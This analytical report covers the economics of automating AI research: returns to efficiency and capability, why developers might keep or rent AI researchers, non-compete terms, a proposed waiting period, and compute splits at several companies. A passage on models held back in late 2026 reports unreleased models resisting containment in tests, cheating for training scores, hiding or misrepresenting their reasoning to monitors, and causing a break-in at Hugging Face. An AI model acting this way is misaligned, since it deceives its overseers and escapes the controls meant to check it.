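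For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, which has to be above one for progress to keep going. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. In the baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold (0.92 and 0.86 in logarithms), so the return is 1.07. Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed.

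The return on capability is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli estimates it using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The 60% estimate assumes that whether AI can do a task depends on how long it takes a person, but a short decision about which project to cancel might be harder to automate than a long programming job.

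Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above one in 49% of them. Only the return on capability was above one in 37%, only the return on efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of simulations that accelerate when the inputs come from ranges that cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

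The simulations' results differ mainly because their rates of efficiency progress differ. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Researchers disagree widely about this rate. One estimate, based on the prices of running open-weight models and adjusted for better hardware, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is that it grows by about 9% a year. Used alone, the first would give returns of about 1.36 and the second about 0.10. Tadepalli combines them with two other estimates, so the baseline of 1.07 depends partly on how each is weighted.

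Developers also have the strongest profit motive to improve efficiency, since they keep more of the gain from lower running costs than from new capabilities. Efficiency improvements also let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. A company that cares only about its margins could therefore relax the tighter of Tadepalli's two limits without aiming for an intelligence explosion.

However, Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so both returns could be well above one even while thousands of those researchers waited for test results. The model also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than the best humans, which might make more progress from each experiment. We can't adjust the 49% for either omission without knowing how well judgement replaces chips, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish from their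 data.

### Faster research in a slow economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It models production as a set of tasks that depend on each other, so the slowest ones limit the total. Much of the gain from automation comes from moving more tasks to machines, which have improved much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

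Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model to this history and simulate the future. Economic growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. Even a scenario that ends with infinite income looks much like the others for the first 75 years. The paper is at an early stage, and they expect the numbers to change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work was automated.

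Their result is compatible with a rapid acceleration in AI research, because Jones and Tonetti measure something different from Tadepalli. AI companies could improve their algorithms very quickly while slower tasks held back the rest of the economy. This is an economy-wide version of the gap between narrow and broad capabilities. The lag would also limit how much revenue AI companies could raise to buy more compute.

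Bottlenecks in the wider economy also weaken the argument for renting AI labour to customers. A law firm with 900 times as much drafting capacity still has to wait for judges and clients. But ordinary work is larger and more varied than AI research, so it can use many more copies before an extra one adds almost nothing. A shortage of experiments is therefore more likely to lead an owner to rent out AI labour if it has a very large AI workforce than if it has a few thousand copies.

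### Research speed in late 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index was rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

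AI had made 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a human gave instructions fewer than three times. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote important parts.

Having AI systems write most of the code doesn't necessarily speed up research by much. If programming takes a third of the time on a project, an AI system that does it instantly makes the project only 1.5 times as fast. Experiments still take as long as before, and a company may need more of them as easy improvements run out.

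On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could help greatly with that work while progress stayed on its old trend, especially if progress would otherwise have slowed, so the remark need not be a reversal. Kavukcuoglu also gave no new measurement to compare with the October figures.

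OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code, before the later training that teaches models to solve problems and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

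AI researchers might have caused some of this, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. If OpenAI fixed its problems and then applied two years of human research and unused compute at once, the loss would drop quickly for a while. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but treats it as the default explanation. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

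Pretraining loss also misses a large part of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer shares the company's loss curve, also stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI was therefore making more progress before 2026 than its loss curve suggests, and a sevenfold change in the curve probably overstates the change in overall progress.

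The evidence from Anthropic is harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's published graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The larger models could explain the jump without any help from AI researchers. The faster progress afterwards is better evidence that AI researchers contributed, though extra compute could also have caused it.

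Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models show rapid improvement in the skills AI research needs. They also find those skills increasingly hard to measure. Better skills make each AI researcher more useful, but outsiders still can't tell how many experiments each one needs.

Another clue is how companies use their own chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, so it could still be fairly small. These models may also be taking over programmers' work without reducing the need for experiments, in which case we can infer little about the elasticity from the increase. But OpenAI was short of compute at the time, and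 it still chose to give more of its research chips to AI workers instead of using them for more experiments.

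## Why a firm might keep its best AI workers

OpenAI can both sell its coding models and use them for research, dividing its chips between the two. Refusing to sell a model at all makes commercial sense only if the firm gains from others not having it.

### When selling costs more than it earns

A firm should rent out a system if the profit, after subtracting the compute's opportunity cost, is greater than the loss it expects from leakage. Leakage is what rivals learn because outsiders can use the system. If customers would otherwise buy the firm's previous model, only the extra profit from the new one counts. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from its old model and would earn $12 billion from the new one gives up $2 billion a year by holding the new one back.

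Suppose the buyer is a rival lab with a worse model, and a unit of AI labour costs $1 to run on either firm's model. If the developer's model gets 5% more done per unit, the rival will pay at most $1.05 for it. At that price, $100 million of sales brings the developer a profit of about $4.8 million. If the developer's model instead gets four times as much done, it can charge $4 a unit, and the same sales bring a profit of $75 million. If what the rival learns would cost the developer $20 million in later sales, the developer should sell only if its model gets more than 25% more done per unit than the rival's.

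Protecting the large lead might also be worth more. If what the rival learns would cost the developer $80 million in the second case, the developer should refuse in both cases.

*The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous draft paper about two competing AI labs, has a general version of this rule. The leader sells access if

E × (1 − e^(−ag)) ≥ ℓ(E) × ΔV(g)

Here E is the amount the buyer spends, g is the gap in capability, and a measures how strongly capability raises the value of the work. The price of a unit is e^(ag), which was $1.05 and $4 in the example. On the right, ℓ(E) is how much the buyer learns, and ΔV(g) is how much value the seller loses per unit of that learning. When the two labs are equally capable, g and the profit are both zero, so the leader refuses access if leakage harms it at all. With a large lead, it can start selling again, provided that getting further ahead would be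 worth little to it.

The rule is only an illustration. According to the notes on a later version, *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races*, testing it would require private records of who asked for access and why the developer refused. In the model, the buyer competes with the developer, but most customers don't. A law firm that rents an AI system to review contracts probably learns very little about how to train one. A developer would therefore want to sell to law firms and refuse rival labs, but a rival could sign up under another name.

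Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. He argued that one or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup. A developer with a narrow lead, as he described OpenAI and Anthropic, might do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older ones. He expects competition to push down the model's price soon anyway, leaving most of the profit to whoever has the best products and the compute to run them.

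### What a firm gains by keeping a model

Distillation is the most direct form of leakage, since a rival can train on the answers it buys. Companies that resell a model inside their own products can also learn from how users respond to its work. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay written for a blog prize, gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. Cursor can see which of those models' suggested changes programmers accept and train its own models on those choices.

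The essay mainly argues that some advantages lose value when more firms have them. Its example is financial trading, where the largest firms make as much as $50 billion a year. It proposes that the total value of an advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Under that rule, a trading method worth $12 billion a year to one firm would be worth $6 billion in total to two, or $3 billion each. A developer that used the method and also sold it to one trading firm would get at most $6 billion, half of what it could make by not selling it.

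The exact rule is an assumption, but something like it is plausible in trading, because firms that spot the same bargain bid up its price. It is much less plausible for most other work. If two hospitals use the same AI system to write letters to patients, neither hospital's letters become less useful.

AI research is closer to trading in this respect, because much of its payoff depends on being ahead. An AI researcher that every developer can hire gives none of them a lead. The more a developer's own research depends on its AI system, the more it loses if rivals can hire that system too, which gives it a reason to refuse sales.

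Readers of the essay doubted that AI companies would do well in other industries. One asked why the owners of shopping centres rent out units instead of running all the shops. Another pointed out that the heads of AI companies lack the skills to manage a drug company, and expected them to move into software first. Both objections fit the general case for renting, which is that a customer who knows the business can usually get more out of the AI labour than its developer can, and the developer can charge for part of the difference.

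### Why firms sell anyway

AI firms use revenue from sales to buy chips, so a firm that stopped selling its best model would have to find that money elsewhere. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* estimates that private investors could fund only about one more round of losses. A commenter replied that companies could keep raising money by going public, as Anthropic has since done. But public investors also care about revenue. Big Technology warned that withholding the best models would probably destroy the business of selling them by the token.

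Competitors also weaken the case for keeping a model. If another developer sells one that is just as good, rivals can learn from that one, and holding back protects very little. Suppose each of two developers would make $30 million by selling, and each would lose $50 million if outsiders learned from either model. If both hold back, neither wants to sell first, because it would lose $20 million overall. Once one sells, both lose the $50 million, so the other may as well collect its $30 million. Holding back can therefore last only while every developer with a comparable model does it. Kantrowitz thought there might soon be five, six or seven such developers.

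Customers also give an AI system work its developer would never think of. A company that uses its models only for AI research will see them write training code and analyse experiments thousands of times, but it won't learn much about how they handle an insurance claim with half the documents missing. This matters even to a firm that cares mainly about research, because it needs to know which improvements customers would pay for.

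However, much of this practice doesn't feed directly into training. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what business customers send or receive, though it may use feedback they choose to give. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* contains a similar promise. Developers can still learn from complaints, cancelled contracts and the kinds of work customers stop buying. They could also get some of the practice without a public release by paying experts to set realistic tasks. The need for practice is therefore a good reason to have some outside users, but it does less to justify selling to everyone.

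### Customers who must not compete

Developers can also sell the labour on condition that nobody uses it to compete with them. Under Anthropic's current commercial terms, customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without approval, or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's rule for individual users is wider and, read literally, covers training any AI model.

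A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with some exceptions. The older *Business Terms* list two exceptions, which let customers use output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they didn't distribute those models, and to adjust OpenAI's own models for their needs.

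These clauses cover more than distillation. A rival lab that asks Claude to find a bug in its training code is using Anthropic's service to build a competing model, even if it doesn't train that model on Claude's answers. The same lab could still hire Claude to check its leases. AI research that competes with the developer may therefore be the one kind of AI labour outsiders can't freely hire, although Anthropic's wording also covers other competing products, such as coding tools.

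Anthropic showed in 2025 that it would limit sales to a customer because of who was going to own it. In June, after reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding tool company that sold its users access to Claude, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of compute and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access.

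So both parts of the keep-or-rent condition were involved. Anthropic feared helping a competitor, and it lost little by refusing because it could sell the same compute to someone else. Windsurf hadn't become a worse customer. Its case also shows the risk of building a business on rented AI labour, since Anthropic's current terms let it end an agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rule on competition.

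A ban on competing research changes the rental market described earlier, in which AI labour went to whoever would pay most for it. Suppose an hour of an AI researcher's work is worth $50 to a rival lab, $30 to the developer's own research team and $10 to ordinary customers. In an open market, the rival would hire the researcher. Under the ban, the developer could earn only $10 an hour by renting the researcher out, so it keeps the researcher for its own team. It gives up the rival's $50 for work worth $30, so the ban is worthwhile only if the rival's research would reduce the developer's future profit by more than $20 an hour.

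Barring rivals from hiring the leader's AI researchers also restores part of the advantage that Yudkowsky claimed for the leader in 2008. Hanson had answered that anyone with money could buy research at the market price. But a rival that can't legally hire the leader's AI researchers at any price has to use its own or find another seller. Competition among developers may not help the rival, because each developer has the same reason to refuse the others.

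The clauses are hard to enforce, though. Code for training a fraud detector looks much like code for training a chatbot, and a developer sees only what the customer sends. Many customers also do AI research that doesn't compete with anyone. Under the commercial terms, a bank can hire Claude to help with its fraud detector, and a university could probably use it to study new training methods. If the university publishes what it finds, competing labs can read it.

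### What open-weight models change

A lab that can't hire a leading developer's model can download an open-weight one and run it on rented chips. The open-weight model's developer can't suspend a copy running on someone else's computers, although the licence may set conditions. The lab can also train the model further for research, usually more freely than it could train a model rented by the token.

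How much the lab loses depends on how far behind the open model is. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was four months. The best score on its index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap would be a little under five points. If each point makes research staff 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's survey, staff with the leading model would get about 1.5 times as much done as staff with the open one. With their lower figure of 4% a point, the ratio would be 1.2. Either would be a real handicap in a close race, but open models still give the excluded lab most of the AI labour it would have hired.

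The gap is wider if the leading developer uses a stronger model internally than the one it sells. If the internal model is another four months ahead, the ratio rises to about 2.2, or 1.4 with the lower figure. These numbers assume that progress continues at the same rate and that benchmark scores reflect research ability equally well for open and closed models. The second assumption probably makes the handicap look smaller than it is.

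Open-weight developers also rely partly on copying the models that companies sell. The leading companies would therefore probably lose less to these competitors over time if they stopped selling their best systems. The four-month lag comes from a market where the leaders mostly sell what they have, and it may be a poor guide to one where they don't.

### Models that stayed inside in late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. It draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

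The report's reasons are about safety. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They had become better at cheating to get high scores in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

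In this account, commercial pressure favours releasing the models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which they would be unlikely to say if keeping the models were clearly more profitable. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

The case for a commercial motive is weaker. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* claims that companies keep models to themselves for longer than safety testing requires, but gives no dates or examples. Big Technology presented hoarding as something companies might do, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejecting it: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Altman has obvious reasons to say so, since OpenAI's customers wouldn't like to hear they will get only second-best models. Still, a public promise discourages hoarding, because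 breaking it would lose the company some of those customers' trust.

A firm's motives can be mixed, and a model it withholds for safety reasons can still give it a commercial advantage. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Some people in the industry want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built on them, for science or office work. Mills reported this as a possible answer to the safety problem, but Kantrowitz also recommended it as a way to make a profit.

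How a firm uses a model internally is better evidence of its motive than whether it sells the model. A firm worried about losing control of a model should also limit what the model does for its own researchers. A firm that wants a head start would refuse to sell the model but run as many copies as it could on AI research. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the first point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had also delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. That delay is hard to explain as an attempt to get ahead.

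Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competitors are more likely to copy a company's safety practices if it is in front, though he admits that being in front also speeds up the field. A company that believes this has another reason to protect its lead, and might do so even when renting out its best AI workers would earn it more.

### A wait before building the next model

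The same essay proposes five principles for American AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. In a passage quoted by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

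A rule that made developers wait before using a new model for AI research would remove the most valuable reason to keep the model, at least during the wait. Suppose an hour of compute is worth $15 to a developer when the new model does AI research on it and $10 when the old model does, and customers would pay $12 for an hour of the new model's work. Without the rule, the developer would make more by using the new model for research than by selling its work. During the wait, it can only sell the new model's work for $12 or run the old model on research for $10, so it should sell. But if leakage from selling costs more than $2 an hour, it should run the old model on research and leave the new one unsold until the wait ends.

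The wait would also use up much of a developer's head start. Suppose a competitor not covered by the law gets an equally good model four months later and immediately uses it for research. A 60-day wait would cut the leader's head start in using such a model from about 120 days to 60, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 30. Developers under the same law would all have to wait, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. This is a big advantage over a voluntary pause, which sets a company back further the faster its competitors move.

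But the new model might not be ready for sale during the wait. Amodei also wants mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe releases, and those checks could take much of the same 60 to 90 days. The developer would then have a model that it couldn't sell or use to build the next one, though it could still study the model's safety or use it for other internal work.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow over time. A 14-day delay alone changes the commercial choice very little, since it is only about an eighth of a four-month lead.

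Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he called generous. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

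Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six such waits total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with the previous model during each wait.

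Amodei's wording leaves developers some room to avoid the rule. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a firm could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. The rule would also need to define research, because using the new model to speed up the firm's service for customers frees compute for experiments on the next model.

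## Where AI companies and cloud owners put their compute

Amodei's speed limit is still a proposal, so developers divide their compute as they like. None publishes a full account of the split, so outsiders rely on leaked budgets, a few stock-market filings and Epoch AI's estimates based on them.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 is based on reports in The Information and The New York Times. From these, Epoch AI took $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". The R&D total reaches $5 billion only if the research compute cost about $2 billion that year. The extra $1 billion, a fifth of the estimate, depends on an accounting schedule that OpenAI hasn't published.

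Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released in the year to March 2025, excluding the trial runs used to prepare for it. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI has since found the same pattern at other AI labs.

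Experiments are easier to put off than a final training run, so OpenAI could probably have moved much of this 90% to customers at short notice if it had thought that would pay better.

On these figures, R&D accounted for about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In 2025, spending was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. Press reports put the company's cloud spending that year at $16 billion, which would mean about $8 billion for each. Spending on R&D compute therefore rose by about 60%, while spending on inference more than quadrupled.

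OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, are consistent with this. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for compute.

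OpenAI's products have around a billion users, most of whom pay nothing. OpenAI serves them partly to find future subscribers, so it doesn't earn rent on all of its inference compute. Customers therefore haven't necessarily started to outbid research.

The estimate also leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%, or 50% at most, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the increase were 25% and all of it served customers, the R&D share of OpenAI's compute for 2025 would fall from 50% to 40%.

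### Anthropic's filing

Epoch AI based its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending on projections that The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treated as the whole of its R&D compute. It also expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so the cost of running the models for customers would be the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That puts R&D at about 60% of compute spending.

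Better figures became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If everything that didn't serve customers was R&D, the R&D share was above two thirds.

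MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, had to publish detailed accounts too. Here are all the figures together:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of compute | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | not available |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | about $0.61 |
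| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $0.91 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3 billion | over 50%, perhaps over 67% | $0.27 to $0.55 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $6.78 |

The two Chinese companies spent very little on serving customers because they had few paying ones. A developer needs a minimum of research to have a product, so a small developer will devote a large share of its spending to research however much it values research. Both companies also publish the weights of many of their models, which users can run on somebody else's chips.

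In the figures Epoch AI collected, expenses were two to three times revenue at Anthropic, nearly six times at MiniMax and almost twelve times at Z.ai. Investors were paying for nearly all of the research at MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* says that expenses were two to three times revenue at all three companies, which is right only for Anthropic.

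### Is research losing ground to sales?

The answer depends on what research is compared with. Research's share of compute fell at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. At Anthropic it seems to have risen between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the two estimates come from different kinds of accounts, which could explain part of the apparent rise.

Anthropic's spending on research compute per dollar of revenue has fallen from 91 cents to at most 55 cents. Its spending on all compute per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. That quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters that the filing covers.

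Research spending kept growing in dollars. Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Its sales grew so fast that its operating loss for those six months still shrank to $693 million, from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

The ratio of compute to revenue then went back up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. Revenue was $16.8 billion, so compute cost almost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. In three months, compute spending had risen by nearly 80% and revenue by 45%. There is no published split for that quarter, so the extra compute could have gone to either use, or Anthropic could have received chips before it had enough customers for them.

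### What Anthropic gave up

In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from less than $3 billion of compute for customers, or more than $5 of revenue per dollar. It spent more on research compute, which brought in no revenue at the time. If it could have sold more Claude at the same rate, then as a rough estimate it gave up over $5 in sales for each dollar of research compute.

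That is almost certainly too high, because $5 is an average. The next dollar of compute might only have shortened waiting times or served customers who would pay much less. But compute was scarce in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. A company that puts most of its compute into research while it has unserved customers must expect that research to be very valuable.

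A lack of cash doesn't explain the split either. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost fifteen times its compute bill for the half-year. It didn't need to sell more Claude to fund its research, so the revenue loop described earlier, in which sales pay for experiments, was not its tightest limit. Sales did help persuade investors to provide the cash, though.

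In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan centred on building AI systems that improve AI, in which Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This matches the earlier argument that developers do research partly to protect existing sales. Anthropic's third quarter may be an example. Its revenue grew more slowly than in the second quarter, when it had more than doubled, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that had become less impressive compared with OpenAI's.

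A prospectus is imperfect evidence of a company's motives, though, because its lawyers list every risk they can think of and its sales pitch has to justify the spending. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. It might therefore do some research, particularly on safety, that a company interested only in profit would skip.

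OpenAI's record suggests that much of this spending is a bet on later models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably didn't earn back what OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months before its launch, because a newer model replaced it four months later. It adds that this research probably helped with later models, and that visible progress attracts customers and investors. A developer can therefore have a commercial reason to fund research that its next product won't pay for, as long as investors still have confidence in the product after that.

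### Compute bought in advance

Long contracts could lead a developer to use a large share of its compute for research without ever deciding that research pays best. The developer has to order capacity well before it knows how many customers it will have. If too few arrive, it gives up little by running experiments on the spare chips.

Anthropic has $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely can't cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a higher figure, and Parekh's total is about $800 billion, presumably because each counts different agreements. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $800 billion would last twenty years, so Anthropic clearly expects to spend much faster.

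Suppose a developer has committed to $100 billion of compute for a year, planning to use $60 billion of it for customers and $40 billion for research. If customers end up needing only $30 billion, and the developer can't cancel or sublet the excess, research gets $70 billion. The R&D share then rises from 40% to 70% because sales were weak. Likewise, a fall in the R&D share may just mean that a product sold better than expected.

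This makes the R&D share most informative when compute is short. Anthropic's compute split in the first half of 2026 is therefore better evidence of how much it values research than its split would be in a year when it had more compute than its customers needed.

### Nobody reports what AI researchers use

These figures all combine experiments, training runs, synthetic data and the running of AI researchers. No company publishes how much compute it uses to run AI researchers, which is the number most needed to answer this report's question. Two developers that each spent $20 billion on R&D compute would have accounts that looked the same, even if one used $400 million of it to run AI researchers and the other used $6 billion.

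OpenAI came closest to disclosing this number when it reported a 100-fold rise in the share of compute for its internal coding models, but it didn't give the starting share. AI 2027's 5–10% is a projection from a scenario. Even a company that wanted to publish the number would have trouble defining it, because the same coding agent might fix both a billing page and a research experiment.

The share of compute given to AI researchers would also understate how fast this workforce can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a developer's compute grew at the world's rate and the developer kept giving the same fraction of it to AI researchers, they would do about 4.6 times as much work but have only 2.6 times as much compute for their experiments. Outsiders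 tracking this growth would need to know how many tokens the AI researchers produce, as well as which chips they run on.

### Microsoft puts its own products first

A large technology company with its own cloud can rent a new chip to outsiders, run its own products on it, or give it to its own researchers. Microsoft has been unusually open about how it chooses. On its January 28, 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company first covers its own applications, mainly the Copilot assistants for office work and programming (Microsoft, 2026). It then supplies R&D, including the AI researchers it has been hiring. Azure, its cloud business, gets the rest.

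Azure's revenue had grown 39% in the latest quarter, and investors wanted to know why it wasn't growing faster when Microsoft was spending so much. Hood answered that Azure's growth rate "would have been over 40" percent if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

This is weaker evidence of diversion than it first appears. Raising growth from 39% to just over 40% takes about one percentage point, which was worth less than $260 million a quarter, because the whole division that contains Azure had revenue of about $25.5 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. By comparison, Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter was $37.5 billion. "Over 40" could mean 41 or 50, and Hood didn't say which. She also didn't separate the chips used for research from those used for Copilot, so we can't tell how much revenue Microsoft gave up for research alone.

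It makes commercial sense for Microsoft to give its own products priority. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told investors that Microsoft didn't want to maximise only one business while supply was short, and that a Copilot customer is valuable for many years. Microsoft's office-software division had an operating margin of 60% that quarter, compared with 42% for the cloud division. These averages include a lot of ordinary software, so they don't show that an extra chip earns more in Copilot than in the cloud business, but they help explain why Microsoft would hope so.

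Nadella justified the research allocation differently, telling investors that "compute is also R&D". This treats a researcher's chips like a researcher's salary, as an expense that should eventually pay off, without comparing the return to the rent the chips could earn. Microsoft might also want its own models to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, a benefit it would get even if those models never earned much.

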